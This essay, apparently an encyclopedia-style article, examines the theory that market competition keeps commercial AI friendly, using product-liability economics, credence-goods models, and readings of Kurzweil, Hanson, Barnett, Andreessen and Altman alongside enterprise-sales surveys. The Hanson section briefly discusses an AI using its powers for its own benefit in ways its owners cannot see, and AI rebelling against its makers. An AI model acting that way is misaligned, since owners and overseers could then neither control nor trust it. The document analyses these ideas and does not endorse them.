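# Market competition as the assumed force keeping commercial AI friendly

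## What the theory says and the economics behind it

Companies build most of today's advanced artificial intelligence and sell it as chatbot subscriptions, coding assistants for software firms, and access to the underlying models for businesses that make their own products from them. A common view, here called the market theory, is that competition for customers is enough, or nearly enough, to make commercial AI friendly. A friendly system is helpful to its users and honest with them, and harms neither them nor anyone else. According to the theory, a firm whose assistant misleads or endangers people will lose business to a firm whose assistant does neither, so the firms that survive will be those with the better assistants.

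Company essays, forecasts and future scenarios often take the theory for granted. Its reasoning comes from the economics of product safety, where economists and lawyers have asked since the 1970s when and why a manufacturer would spend money to make a car or a painkiller safer.

### The theory at full strength

Buyers prefer products that will not hurt them, and they leave when a product disappoints them. Sellers expect this, so even a seller that cares only about profit will improve its product before buyers leave, and its rivals must match the improvement or lose their own customers. Much of the argument's appeal is that it does not depend on sellers having good motives.

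The record of consumer goods gives the theory real support. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) collects cases in which people stopped buying a product they thought dangerous. The painkiller Tylenol fell from 35% of its market to 5% after contaminated capsules killed seven people in 1982. Its maker brought that share back up to 24% with tamper-resistant packaging and a coupon campaign. The juice company Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996 after an E. coli outbreak killed one person and made sixty ill. Safety can also earn a company money. Volvo has charged more for its cars because of their crash-test results and safety features.

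Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves, but a US government study later blamed the drivers. Buyers may have punished Audi for a danger that didn't exist. Sales depend on what people believe about safety, so the theory works only as well as those beliefs match the facts.

Polinsky and Shavell expect the effect to be strongest for products that sell in large numbers, because journalists and regulators pay the most attention to faults that could affect tens of thousands of people, and because a large firm with several product lines has more reputation to lose. The best-known chatbots fit that description, so they should be where the market theory is most likely to hold in AI.

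For the theory to hold, five questions need the answer yes, and evidence bears on each of them.

1. Can buyers recognise a friendly system? If they cannot tell it from an unfriendly one, they have no way to reward it.
2. Do they choose what is good for them? People who can tell flattery from sound advice may still prefer the flattery.
3. Does the seller earn more by supplying it? A firm that lives on advertising may gain more from an hour of idle chat than from a good answer in ten seconds.
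4. Are the people harmed among the buyers? Somebody who never bought the product cannot stop buying it.
5. Does rivalry leave time and money for safety? Testing takes weeks or months, and a competitor can use them to release first.

### When markets deliver safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, applies standard economics to AI companies. It lists demanding conditions for market competition to keep their products safe. Companies must know how safe their products are. Buyers must know too, either before release or by seeing what goes wrong afterwards, and they must act on a preference for the safer product by refusing the dangerous one or paying less for it. Companies must also look far enough ahead, and deal with the same customers and regulators often enough, for a lost reputation to hurt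 them.

Companies invest the socially optimal amount in safety if markets work well, buyers and sellers have perfect information about expected harm, and there are no externalities (costs or benefits that fall on third parties and so are not included in the price). At the optimal amount, one more dollar of precaution would prevent only a dollar's worth of harm.

Suppose, as Polinsky and Shavell do, that a $25 safety guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of accident losses. Buyers who understand this will pay the extra $25, so the manufacturer fits the guard without any law requiring it. If the same guard cost $125, the manufacturer would leave it off. Economists would call that socially optimal too, even though the saw would be less safe, because the guard would cost more than the losses it prevents.

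Daughety and Reinganum (2011), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, put the same reasoning into a short model. Let *x* be the care a firm takes. The cost of making one unit, *c(x)*, rises with care, while the expected harm from one unit, *h(x)*, falls. Take a world with no liability law, where the buyer bears all the harm. A buyer who can see *x* subtracts *h(x)* from what she would pay for a harmless version. If the harmless version would sell for *P*, the firm's margin on each unit is

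*P − h(x) − c(x)*.

The firm maximizes that margin by choosing the level of care that minimizes *h(x) + c(x)*. It takes the buyer's harm into account because that harm lowers the price it can charge. A planner concerned only with total welfare would choose the same level of care, since the sum includes every cost.

In this model, a monopolist chooses the same level of care as a firm with a hundred rivals. Competition changes the price and the quantity sold but not safety, because the incentive to be safe comes entirely from informed buyers. This is awkward for the market theory as people usually put it, since the fact that many firms are competing doesn't establish anything about safety unless buyers also know what they are getting.

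Daughety and Reinganum then assume that buyers cannot see *x*, so the price depends on how much care they guess the firm has taken. Extra care now raises the firm's costs without raising the price, so the firm takes only the minimum. Buyers correctly expect this and pay only for the minimum. A firm willing to sell a safer product at a fair price cannot do so, because buyers have no reason to believe the product is safer. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in 1970 for used cars, where owners of good cars withdraw from a market that pays only for average ones.

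If firms can prove their quality cheaply, the best one will do so, then the next best, and so on down, because buyers begin to take silence as a sign of low quality. If firms can't, strict liability makes *h(x)* one of the firm's own costs again by requiring the seller to pay for harm whatever precautions it took. Daughety and Reinganum favour such a rule when care is hidden, unless litigation is extremely expensive. Their survey leaves out harm to non-customers and irrational behaviour by buyers, so the model doesn't address two of the five questions.

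### Why the conditions fit AI badly

Askell and colleagues think that AI companies face the same incentives as other manufacturers, only weaker. One of their reasons is that buyers know little about what they are buying. Passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and customers are no better able to inspect a neural network, whose decisions even specialists struggle to explain. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but that is a poor plan when a failure might be irreversible.

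Developers may not know whether their systems are safe either. A company that wrongly believes its system is safe will spend too little on precautions, even if its customers are vigilant and would pay for more. Externalities are another problem. The people who lose work to automation may not be the ones who gain from it, and a general loss of trust in online information is too diffuse to make any one firm pay for it. Future generations cannot punish a company at all. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster that would cost more than that.

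Regulation could fill some of these gaps, but regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move abroad. The last reason is more speculative. If AI progress came in a sudden jump, one firm could get years ahead of everyone else. The value of its technology would then depend little on customer feedback, so market pressure would have little effect on the firm. Askell and colleagues also argue that competition can itself reduce spending on safety, because developers face a collective action problem.

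These 2019 arguments come from economic theory and include no measurements of how AI buyers behave. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, though they say they do not find this plausible. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since other motives mostly push towards more care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, similarly describes weak incentives where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a possible competitive disadvantage for firms that spend heavily on reducing risk.

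### Search, experience and credence qualities

Buyers can know more about some qualities of a product than others, and economists classify these qualities by when the buyer finds out about them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces the classification to Phillip Nelson in 1970 and to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who added the last category in 1973.

A search quality is one that buyers can check before they pay, such as the cut of a jacket or, in AI, the subscription price and the look of the interface. An experience quality is one that buyers can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of a wine or whether a chatbot's drafts sound like the user's own writing. A credence quality is one that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. For example, a car owner who pays for a new filter cannot tell from driving the car whether the mechanic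 changed it.

Much of what makes an AI system friendly is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) gives the examples of a fluent answer with fabricated citations, a program that fails only in rare cases, and medical advice that persuades a layman but is wrong. Some economists, including Dulleck and colleagues, use the term for a slightly different situation, in which the buyer sees the result but never knew what he needed. A patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice has both problems.

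Zhang and colleagues model two AI firms competing when only a fraction *λ* of buyers can understand the certificate that proves a system is reliable. Reliability is worth *v* to each user, but it makes the system slower, which reduces its value by *ℓ*. On average, buyers therefore see an advantage of *λv − ℓ*. For example, if reliability is worth $10, the delay takes away $2, and one buyer in ten can understand the certificate, the reliable system looks $1 worse than its rival on average but is actually $8 better for the user. It is also more expensive to build and run. Both firms can then settle on low quality, even though firms and users would be better off overall if one firm offered the reliable system. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It shows that this outcome is possible under its stated assumptions, but it does not estimate how many real buyers can understand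 a certificate.

### Customer, user and third party

So far "the buyer" has been one person who pays for the product, uses it and suffers if it fails. With AI, different people often fill these roles. The customer is whoever pays the seller, such as a user, an employer or an advertiser. The user is whoever interacts with the system, whether or not they pay. A third party neither buys nor uses the system but is affected by it.

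Courts in the United States use software to estimate the risk of releasing an accused person before trial. If a county buys such a tool for a judge, the county is the customer, the judge is the user, and the accused is a third party. Askell and colleagues use these tools as an example of an externality, since a biased score is more likely to harm the accused than the purchaser. Because the accused aren't customers, they can't take their business elsewhere, so a tool that is cheap, quick and pleasant to use could sell well for years while keeping the wrong people in jail.

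Polinsky and Shavell, who have more faith in market forces than most legal scholars, openly acknowledge this limit. They note that a pizzeria loses business if its pizza poisons customers, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. It can be unclear who counts as a third party. Daughety and Reinganum report that Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, a reply to Polinsky and Shavell, ask whether family members who breathe a smoker's smoke at home are third parties or close enough to the customer that harm to them would reduce sales.

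### Whether competition helps or suffices

People who disagree about the market theory are often arguing about different claims. The weak version is that competition makes commercial AI friendlier than it would otherwise be. The strong version is that competition alone is enough to keep it friendly. Evidence for the weak version can be mistaken for evidence for the strong one.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers. Competition generally makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because an agency with lower accident costs gains at its rivals' expense, and this supports the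 weak version. However, the provider may spend too little, because it has to bargain over fees and captures only part of the benefit. The result also assumes that mistakes hurt the agency, through its reputation or a fine, and the theoretical model leaves out catastrophic risks.

In an experiment that separates the two versions more clearly, Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade as buyers and sellers in a market where only the seller knew whether the buyer needed a cheap or an expensive service. They switched four features on and off, including competition between sellers and a liability rule requiring sellers to meet the buyer's need. Competition lowered prices and maximized trade. Without the liability rule, however, it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided the cheap service to buyers who needed the expensive one. For comparison, Dulleck and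 colleagues cite earlier experiments with experience goods, in which competition did raise efficiency. Laboratory traders are not AI companies, but the contrast suggests that even the weak version depends on the kind of quality involved.

A purely commercial version of the theory credits customers alone. Another version credits both competition and law, because courts and regulators make certain failures expensive for firms. Writers easily move from one version to the other. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* comes close to the commercial version when it argues that liability law should have a selective role because market forces will foster safer products. Polinsky and Shavell similarly conclude that product liability is often not worth its legal costs for widely sold goods, but their argument relies on safety regulation as well as market forces, so it supports doing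 without product liability for these goods while keeping regulation.

Success stories from other industries need the same care. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why they do not all cut corners on safety to get there. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability, industry rules and market forces have together raised the lowest standard a firm can get away with. Safe medicines are therefore evidence that competition combined with law can work, but little evidence of what customers would have achieved alone. The purely commercial strong version relies on customers alone, so it needs a yes to all five questions, with no court or regulator to make up for a no.

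## Finding the assumption in a vision or scenario

Few people who write about the future of AI say outright that market competition will keep commercial AI friendly. More often they describe a world in which AI systems behave well and many companies sell them, and leave readers to connect the two. To test such a vision, a reader first has to work out what its author thinks keeps the AI friendly.

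### How to read for it

A reader can start with the passage where the author explains why the AI behaves well, which is often short and may come many pages after the description of the AI. Authors give several kinds of reason. Engineers may have solved the alignment problem, meaning they can reliably give a system the goals they intend. Governments may forbid harmful systems. The machines may copy human brains and so inherit human morals. Or companies may have to please customers who could buy from somebody else. Only the last reason is the market theory, though authors often combine it with one of the others.

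Some authors don't explain why an AI stays friendly, so the reader has to infer the reason from the setting. A novel might describe a household assistant in 2040 that gives honest advice about money and health. Three companies sell rival versions. The narrator's neighbour has just switched from one to another, and a model that lied to its owners went out of production years ago. No inspector or safety engineer appears in the book. Competition is the only explanation in the book for the assistant's honesty, although the novelist never states it. A reader can check this guess by imagining that one company sells the only assistant and customers cannot leave. If the assistant's honesty then seems puzzling, the market was probably the unstated explanation.

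This reading is still a guess, because the novelist may believe that any machine clever enough to give good advice will also be honest, or may simply be writing a book about a marriage. The absence of regulators proves little, since novels set in the present rarely mention food inspectors either, and nobody concludes that competition alone keeps restaurant kitchens clean.

The last step is to write the reasoning as answers to the five questions on which the market theory depends. Each answer should come with a quotation from the author or a note that there is none. A missing answer shows where the vision depends on evidence the author hasn't given, but it doesn't refute the vision.

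Competition can give a company a reason to build a friendly system, but the company must also know how to build one. An author who relies on the market for the motive usually also assumes that engineers will have the ability. This second assumption is easy to miss, and the two need separate evidence.

### Kurzweil's free market and Hibbard's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, stated the theory unusually directly in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicts that people will merge with highly intelligent machines. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (Hibbard, 2005) reports that Kurzweil thought an "open free-market system" would build human values into AI most successfully. He contrasts this with "secretive government programs" for controlling AI.

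Kurzweil also gives a reason unrelated to markets. He writes that AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains", and so "it will reflect our values because it will be us." *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary on his predictions, describes a similar plan to pattern machine intelligence on human brains, with human morals built in. If that worked, AI would have human values even if a single government built all of it. Kurzweil's sentence about free markets is therefore the one to cite for the market theory, rather than his prediction that we will merge with machines.

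Kurzweil's replies to critics need the same care. The web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints part of them. He answers the worry that only the rich will benefit by predicting that prices will fall until the technologies are "almost free". He treats regulation mainly as something that might slow progress, and neither answer concerns how an AI system will behave.

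Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, asked which people Kurzweil meant by "us". His own answer was the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allow it. The same question applies to "human values". In a market, people's wishes count in proportion to what they can spend, so a free market could work perfectly and still produce AI that mostly reflects the wishes of rich customers. Kurzweil's prediction of nearly free technology partly answers this, because everyone could then afford the products, but being able to afford a product doesn't give everyone an equal say in its design.

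Hibbard also compared AI with nuclear weapons. People build and control those too, he wrote, and Kurzweil could hardly believe that an open market would have handled them better than secretive government programs did. He noted that Kurzweil had just co-written a *New York Times* article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The comparison is a good argument against the view that free markets suit every dangerous technology, but a weaker one against the market theory of chatbots, because millions of people choose a chatbot for themselves and can stop using it. Hibbard also asserts that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons or viruses, but he doesn't show this in the review.

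Hibbard's better point may be that Kurzweil offers only two choices, a secret programme or an open market. Hibbard wanted publicly agreed regulation instead. In *Open Source AI* he argued that machines much more intelligent than humans would require changes in legal and economic systems if any human values were to survive.

### Hanson's incentives, with and without customers

The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has a more detailed argument, which changed over fifteen years. In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he considered whether AI systems would cooperate with their creators or rebel against them. He wrote that people running an AI project have "reasonably strong incentives to avoid this problem".

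The argument doesn't involve customers, which separates it from the market theory it resembles, even though the title mentions products. The makers take care because a rebellious AI would hurt them, and the same reasoning would apply to a government laboratory that sold nothing. Hanson also limited his claim. With an extremely destructive AI, a project might receive a larger share of the gains from success than of the losses from failure, and he thought this might justify "wider regulation". He expected failures to come mainly from poor judgment, when project leaders think they have firmer control over their creations than they do. The most biased leaders worried him most, and he suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help correct them.

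By April 2023, the argument included customers. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson opposed a petition for a six-month pause in AI research and described the future he thought most likely, "lawful capitalism". In this future, many organisations supply many AI systems, and law and competition push them to make those systems behave in civil ways that please customers. When a system misbehaves, its makers and their customers suffer most of the harm, so both watch for misbehaviour. Hanson's own words are enough to answer each of the five questions.

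| Question | Hanson's words | The answer they give |
|---|---|---|
| Can buyers recognise a friendly system? | The values in AI are "constantly revealed in typical AI behaviors" | Yes, except when firms cheat customers "in ways they can't see" |
| Do they choose what is good for them? | Customers get "more of what they want compared to alternatives" | Yes, if what they want is good for them |
| Does the seller earn more by supplying it? | "Law and competition" push firms towards civil behaviour | Yes, with help from the law |
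| Are the people harmed among the buyers? | Makers and customers "mostly pay the price" of mistakes | Mostly, with pollution as an exception |
| Does rivalry leave time and money for safety? | Organisations test AI in great detail "because that's cheap" and because they are liable | Yes |

Hanson's first answer is less secure than it looks in the table, because later in the Quillette essay he discusses agency rents, the gains that an agent, such as a hired manager, can take when the owner cannot see exactly what the agent is doing. Hanson writes that an AI doing work its owner cannot easily follow might likewise use its powers for its own benefit, and that owners would have to offer it incentives to behave, as they do with managers. He adds that the economics literature so far does not support the fear that these rents grow as the AI becomes smarter than its owner. Still, the behaviour he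 describes is hidden from the people who are supposed to be watching for it.

Hanson acknowledges that people's choices can be manipulated, and notes that the makers of advertisements and video games have long known how to "hack our psychology". In his view people's main protection, if they have any, is that they hear many competing persuaders and trust other teams to advise them. So his remedy for persuasive AI is more competition among advisers. This would help a person who already suspects an assistant of manipulating her much more than one who enjoys the assistant's company and sees no reason to ask anyone else.

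The answer about earnings depends on who the customer is. When a user pays for her own assistant, giving customers more of what they want means giving her more of what she wants. But advertisers are customers too, and an assistant could serve them better by serving its user worse. Hanson's sentence about customers covers both cases without distinguishing them.

Hanson's largest concession is about harm to outsiders. He says the worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually do not threaten the rest of the world. But if some failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations responsible, he would extend liability law to cover them and might require insurance. He gives no figures for his claim that cheating and pollution are rare exceptions.

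The claim about time and money depends on testing being quick and cheap. A company loses little by running a test that takes an afternoon, but it might lose its place to competitors if the test takes months. Hanson describes the leading AI systems in each area as having "many similarly able competitors", so the competition that gives customers a choice could also give a company a reason to hurry.

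Hanson's market theory relies on law as well as competition, unlike the strong version, in which competition is enough. He includes law in his name for the scenario, in his account of what pushes firms to behave, and in his proposal on liability. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the central passage with approval in *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*. The excerpt includes the phrase "law and competition" but omits the passages where Hanson explains that AI makers are liable for damages and where he proposes wider liability and insurance. Someone who read only the excerpt would think his theory relies more heavily on customers than it does.

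### Barnett on who shapes AI's values

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects market forces and regulation to shape AI's values more than its developers' own values do. He thinks both have already shaped commercial products such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that ignores what its customers want generally loses to one that doesn't, and the law constrains both companies. Barnett also doubts that there will be a "first" human-level system in any meaningful sense, though people who worry about advanced AI often ask what values the first team to build one will give it.

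Barnett explicitly assumes that engineers will solve the technical problem of alignment. He also admits that competition may be weak. Training and running AI is much cheaper at a large scale, so a few firms may dominate the industry, and a government might even take it over. He thinks developers' values still matter, since success could make them very rich and politically powerful. His argument also assumes that future AI will develop gradually from today's commercial products and remain under the same pressures.

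Like Hanson, Barnett credits law as well as competition. His claim is about who influences an AI's values, not whether those values are friendly. If customers shape an AI's values, the AI will tend to do what customers want, and some customers want flattery or help cheating a third party. The argument supports the market theory only if one also assumes that customers want friendly AI. Barnett's practical conclusion is that people should worry less about the virtues of particular AI executives and more about the markets and institutions around them, which would be sensible advice even if customers wanted something harmful.

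### Andreessen's patient tutor

Marc Andreessen cofounded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful", and every adult an assistant with the same virtues. He does not explain there why the tutor would have them. In notes on this passage, the critic Alan Jacobs predicted that Andreessen would not go on to explain how AI could have every human excellence and no human flaw.

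Andreessen does argue that AI will not decide to kill people, because it is code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a program with no goals of its own can still teach a child that the sun goes round the earth, so this argument about the machine's motives doesn't show that the tutor will teach well.

Competition appears much later, in his reply to the fear that AI will enrich only its owners. He argues that the largest possible market for any product is the whole world, so makers will lower prices until everyone can afford it. His examples are Tesla, which used money from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars, and the free chatbots that Microsoft and Google were offering in 2023. Companies do this "precisely because they are greedy", he writes. Like the market theory, this argument is appealing because it doesn't require sellers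 to be generous, but it concerns price and access rather than whether an AI tutor, for example, would be any good.

Near the end of the essay, Andreessen comes closer to a claim about quality when he argues that startups should be free to compete because, even if they fail, their presence will "continuously motivate big companies to be their best". If being their best includes making patient and helpful tutors, competition explains why the tutor he describes has those qualities. He also describes a world with many suppliers and contented users, and he opposes new regulation that would protect large AI companies from their rivals. He warns against a government-protected "cartel", so removing competition would plainly make that world worse in his view. It is reasonable to conclude that he tacitly relies on the market to produce good products, but this conclusion depends on one general sentence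 and the setting.

The vision leaves large gaps in its answers to the five questions. Andreessen does not say how a parent would tell a good tutor from one that merely praises the child, or whether the child would prefer the good one. He says that companies profit from reaching more people, but not who pays when the product is free. To protect third parties from hackers, thieves and terrorists, he relies on criminal law and defensive uses of AI rather than on the market. On the question of time to test, he wants companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", partly because he considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk.

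Publicity from Andreessen's firm, a16z, makes his position sound simpler than it is. The firm described its podcast about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), as a discussion of why the free market should decide the future of AI. When it released the episode again, it wrote of "open markets rather than regulation" in the summary. In the essay, Andreessen accepts existing criminal law, would ban any new harmful use that came to light, and wants governments to work with companies on defence. A critic who answered only the summaries would be attacking a stronger claim than he made.

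### Altman's order of events

*The Gentle Singularity* (2025), by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, looks at first like another vision that relies on market competition to keep AI friendly. Altman expects intelligence "too cheap to meter" and an industry that builds a personalized "brain for the world", and he writes that hundreds of millions of people already rely on ChatGPT. Cheap products and a huge number of users are among the signs that a vision may make this assumption.

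However, he gives a different reason for good behaviour. He suggests the best path might be to first solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term", and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. The systems would then already be well behaved when they reach the mass market. He wants wide access so that no person, company or country holds too much of the technology, and he wants users to have freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on".

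Altman even supplies a counterexample to the market theory. He calls social media feeds "misaligned AI" because their algorithms keep people scrolling by appealing to what they want in the short term and overriding what they want in the long term. These feeds are commercial products with enormous audiences, so if he is right about them, people can go on choosing an unfriendly product for years.

Altman doesn't explain what would make a company finish the alignment work before selling the product. A suspicious reader might assume the answer is market pressure, but public funding, regulation or the developers' own fear of disaster would explain this equally well, and nothing in the essay favours one over the others.

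Secondhand accounts are risky here too. *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (Ars Technica, 2026) says the essay's central thesis seems to be that "AI is all upside". The essay's tone is sunny, but Altman also writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and that a small misalignment could do great harm when multiplied across hundreds of millions of users. A reader who relied on the Ars Technica description would not expect the essay to contain an argument about alignment.

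The same author can rely on different things in different texts. In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, and Altman wrote that the company would make some missteps but would "take feedback and try to fix the missteps very quickly". These fixes would come after release, in response to complaints, which is closer to how a market is supposed to work. But the promise doesn't show whether the company fears losing users or has some other reason to care.

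### A company that needs no customers

A scenario can feature a company that looks fully commercial even though market competition plays no role. Hanson described such a company in a November 2008 blog post, which opens Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of their arguments about whether AI could improve itself very suddenly. UberTool Corp asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found tools that can each help improve the others, and it plans to spend millions improving them together. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson wrote about tools in general, then asked why anyone should find the same plan more believable for a small team of AI minds.

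UberTool has investors and a business plan, but it doesn't belong with the market visions. The company sells almost nothing while it grows, so no customer can punish it by leaving. If it treated the world kindly after its breakthrough, the reason would have to be its owners' character, the law, or some other restraint.

Hanson thought such a plan very unlikely to succeed. In his view, the real person who came closest was Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood better than almost anyone how computer tools could improve one another, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing an industry. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders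 and users.

He also listed conditions that keep competitors close together or drive them apart. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's supplies narrow the gap between the best firm and the rest. The gap widens when one victory makes the next easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial design choices. So when his 2023 scenario assumes "many similarly able competitors", it relies on an argument he had been making since 2008. A reader who sees a phrase like this should ask what keeps the competitors similar, because customers cannot switch to a rival that has fallen far behind.

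The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the debate, put most weight on the conditions that let an advantage compound, and thought these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky used the word to describe an AI's ultimate values and behaviour, so a single mind more powerful than all others could be friendly if it left people unharmed and free. Hanson reworded his sentence. In writing from this circle, a "friendly" outcome may therefore mean only that no project dominated the rest, and a reader who takes it to mean that companies sold good products will wrongly attribute the market theory to the writer.

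## Whether buyers can recognise a safe system and pay for it

The best commercial evidence for the market theory comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees left to start it, partly because they thought OpenAI emphasised products too much and safety too little. If buyers couldn't recognise safety, or didn't care about it, such a company should have struggled. By late 2025 it was one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world, and its executives attributed part of that growth to its caution.

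### What Anthropic's sales show

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *Fortune* that work on safety also helps to produce models that businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability" (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). A bank that puts a chatbot in front of its customers doesn't want it to reveal company secrets or produce hate speech, and many businesses believe that Claude is harder to push into doing either. In the same article, Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude more secure than its competitors.

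In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors figures for their API revenue, which is what businesses pay to build a model into their own products. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion and OpenAI $2.9 billion, although OpenAI was much larger. Amodei argues that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than relying on advertising.

Johnston's account is close to what the market theory predicts. Buyers judged which model was safer and told their supplier, and the supplier acted on it. The revenue is harder to interpret, because Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance at their work, above all coding. The design company Figma had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but it chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI,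 switched to Claude for some office features after finding it better with spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for compiling a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. In Kahn's account, all three wanted a model that did the job well, and safety was not a factor.

The revenue could mean that businesses are paying for safety, or that they are paying for good code and getting safety along with it. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing sales of two models with the same coding ability and price, one clearly safer than the other. Claude's sales figures don't allow that comparison, because Claude led most public coding tests during its fastest growth.

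Claude costs considerably more than rival models, and Kahn found that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. He expected this might change as the models became more alike. If buyers then moved to the cheapest model, safety would have earned Anthropic little. But if banks and hospitals kept paying more for Claude, that would support the theory that competition keeps AI friendly much better than any evidence from 2025.

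This argument also uses "safety" broadly. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. Her test is whether the model does what the customer asked. It is reasonable to pay for that, and customers can check it themselves, but a model could pass this test consistently and still have faults that no customer sees.

### How companies choose their models

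Surveys of business buyers give a broader picture, though many come from firms with a stake in the results. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in 2025, with about a third of the business market compared with a quarter for OpenAI. OpenAI disputed the numbers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), from Andreessen's firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI first. Its survey of 100 senior executives at large companies found that 78% of the companies had OpenAI models in everyday use and 44% had Anthropic's. The two surveys could both be accurate, because Wang and colleagues left out startups that sell AI coding tools, and at least one of the best-known of those relies heavily on Anthropic's Claude.

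Evidence from sources other than investors is also mixed. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey by the news site VentureBeat. Of 162 organisations that named a main platform for running AI agents, 33% chose OpenAI's and 11% chose Anthropic's. Data for the same month from the payments company Ramp, which tracks purchases by businesses on its platform, put Anthropic ahead by 43.8% to 39.8%. Marshall points out that spending records don't show whether a company is trying a product or building on it. They also don't show why the company bought it, which matters more to the market theory than the ranking.

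Buyers asked for their reasons usually name capability first. The executives Wang and colleagues surveyed consistently said they had adopted Anthropic's models for software and data analysis because the models had improved so quickly. About two thirds preferred to buy AI from established software suppliers where they could, citing trust along with easier integration and procurement. Around 80% were comfortable using models hosted directly by the AI companies, up from about 40% in March 2024. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find data security among the reasons for choosing closed models, which run on the developer's systems, over open ones that a company can run itself.

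Other surveys put security higher. The analyst firm Futurum found that 51% of buyers counted data handling and privacy among their main criteria for choosing an AI supplier, ahead of price at 45%. IBM's *How to scale AI in 2026* cites research in which 60% of respondents ranked security, compliance and regulation as top factors. But IBM sells AI to businesses, and managers can tick "security" on a form without committing to spend anything on it. Some of this demand also comes from law, because hospitals, for example, have to satisfy regulators as well as protect patients.

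Purchases are better evidence than survey answers. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they select, has records of a very large number of purchases. *State of AI* (2026), a study of this traffic, found that people used expensive models heavily even though cheap ones were available. It concludes that users will pay more for a model that is significantly better "or has a trust advantage". But the traffic looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether users were paying for quality or for trust. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter data from the previous spring and also found an expensive model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the most used, but it has the same limitation.

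Data retention is the clearest recent example of firms competing over something related to safety. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, October 2026) describes the two companies competing over "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what customers send. Customers wanted this promise and could write it into a contract, but they can't look inside a supplier's data centre to check that the records are gone. This may be why, as Forlini reports, more companies want guaranteed control of their data and are looking at open models, which they can run on their own machines.

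Buyers also learn from using a product. In an earlier survey that Wang and colleagues describe, software developers' rating of Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they had tried a rival, Cursor. Dataiku, which sells AI software, reports a poll of 600 chief information officers in which 74% regretted at least one major AI purchase from the past 18 months. So buyers often choose badly at first but find out later. Many could then move their work elsewhere, since 81% of the companies in the a16z survey were using or testing three or more families of models. Competition is supposed to deal with experience qualities in this way, and it seems to be working in AI.

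### When safety work improves the product

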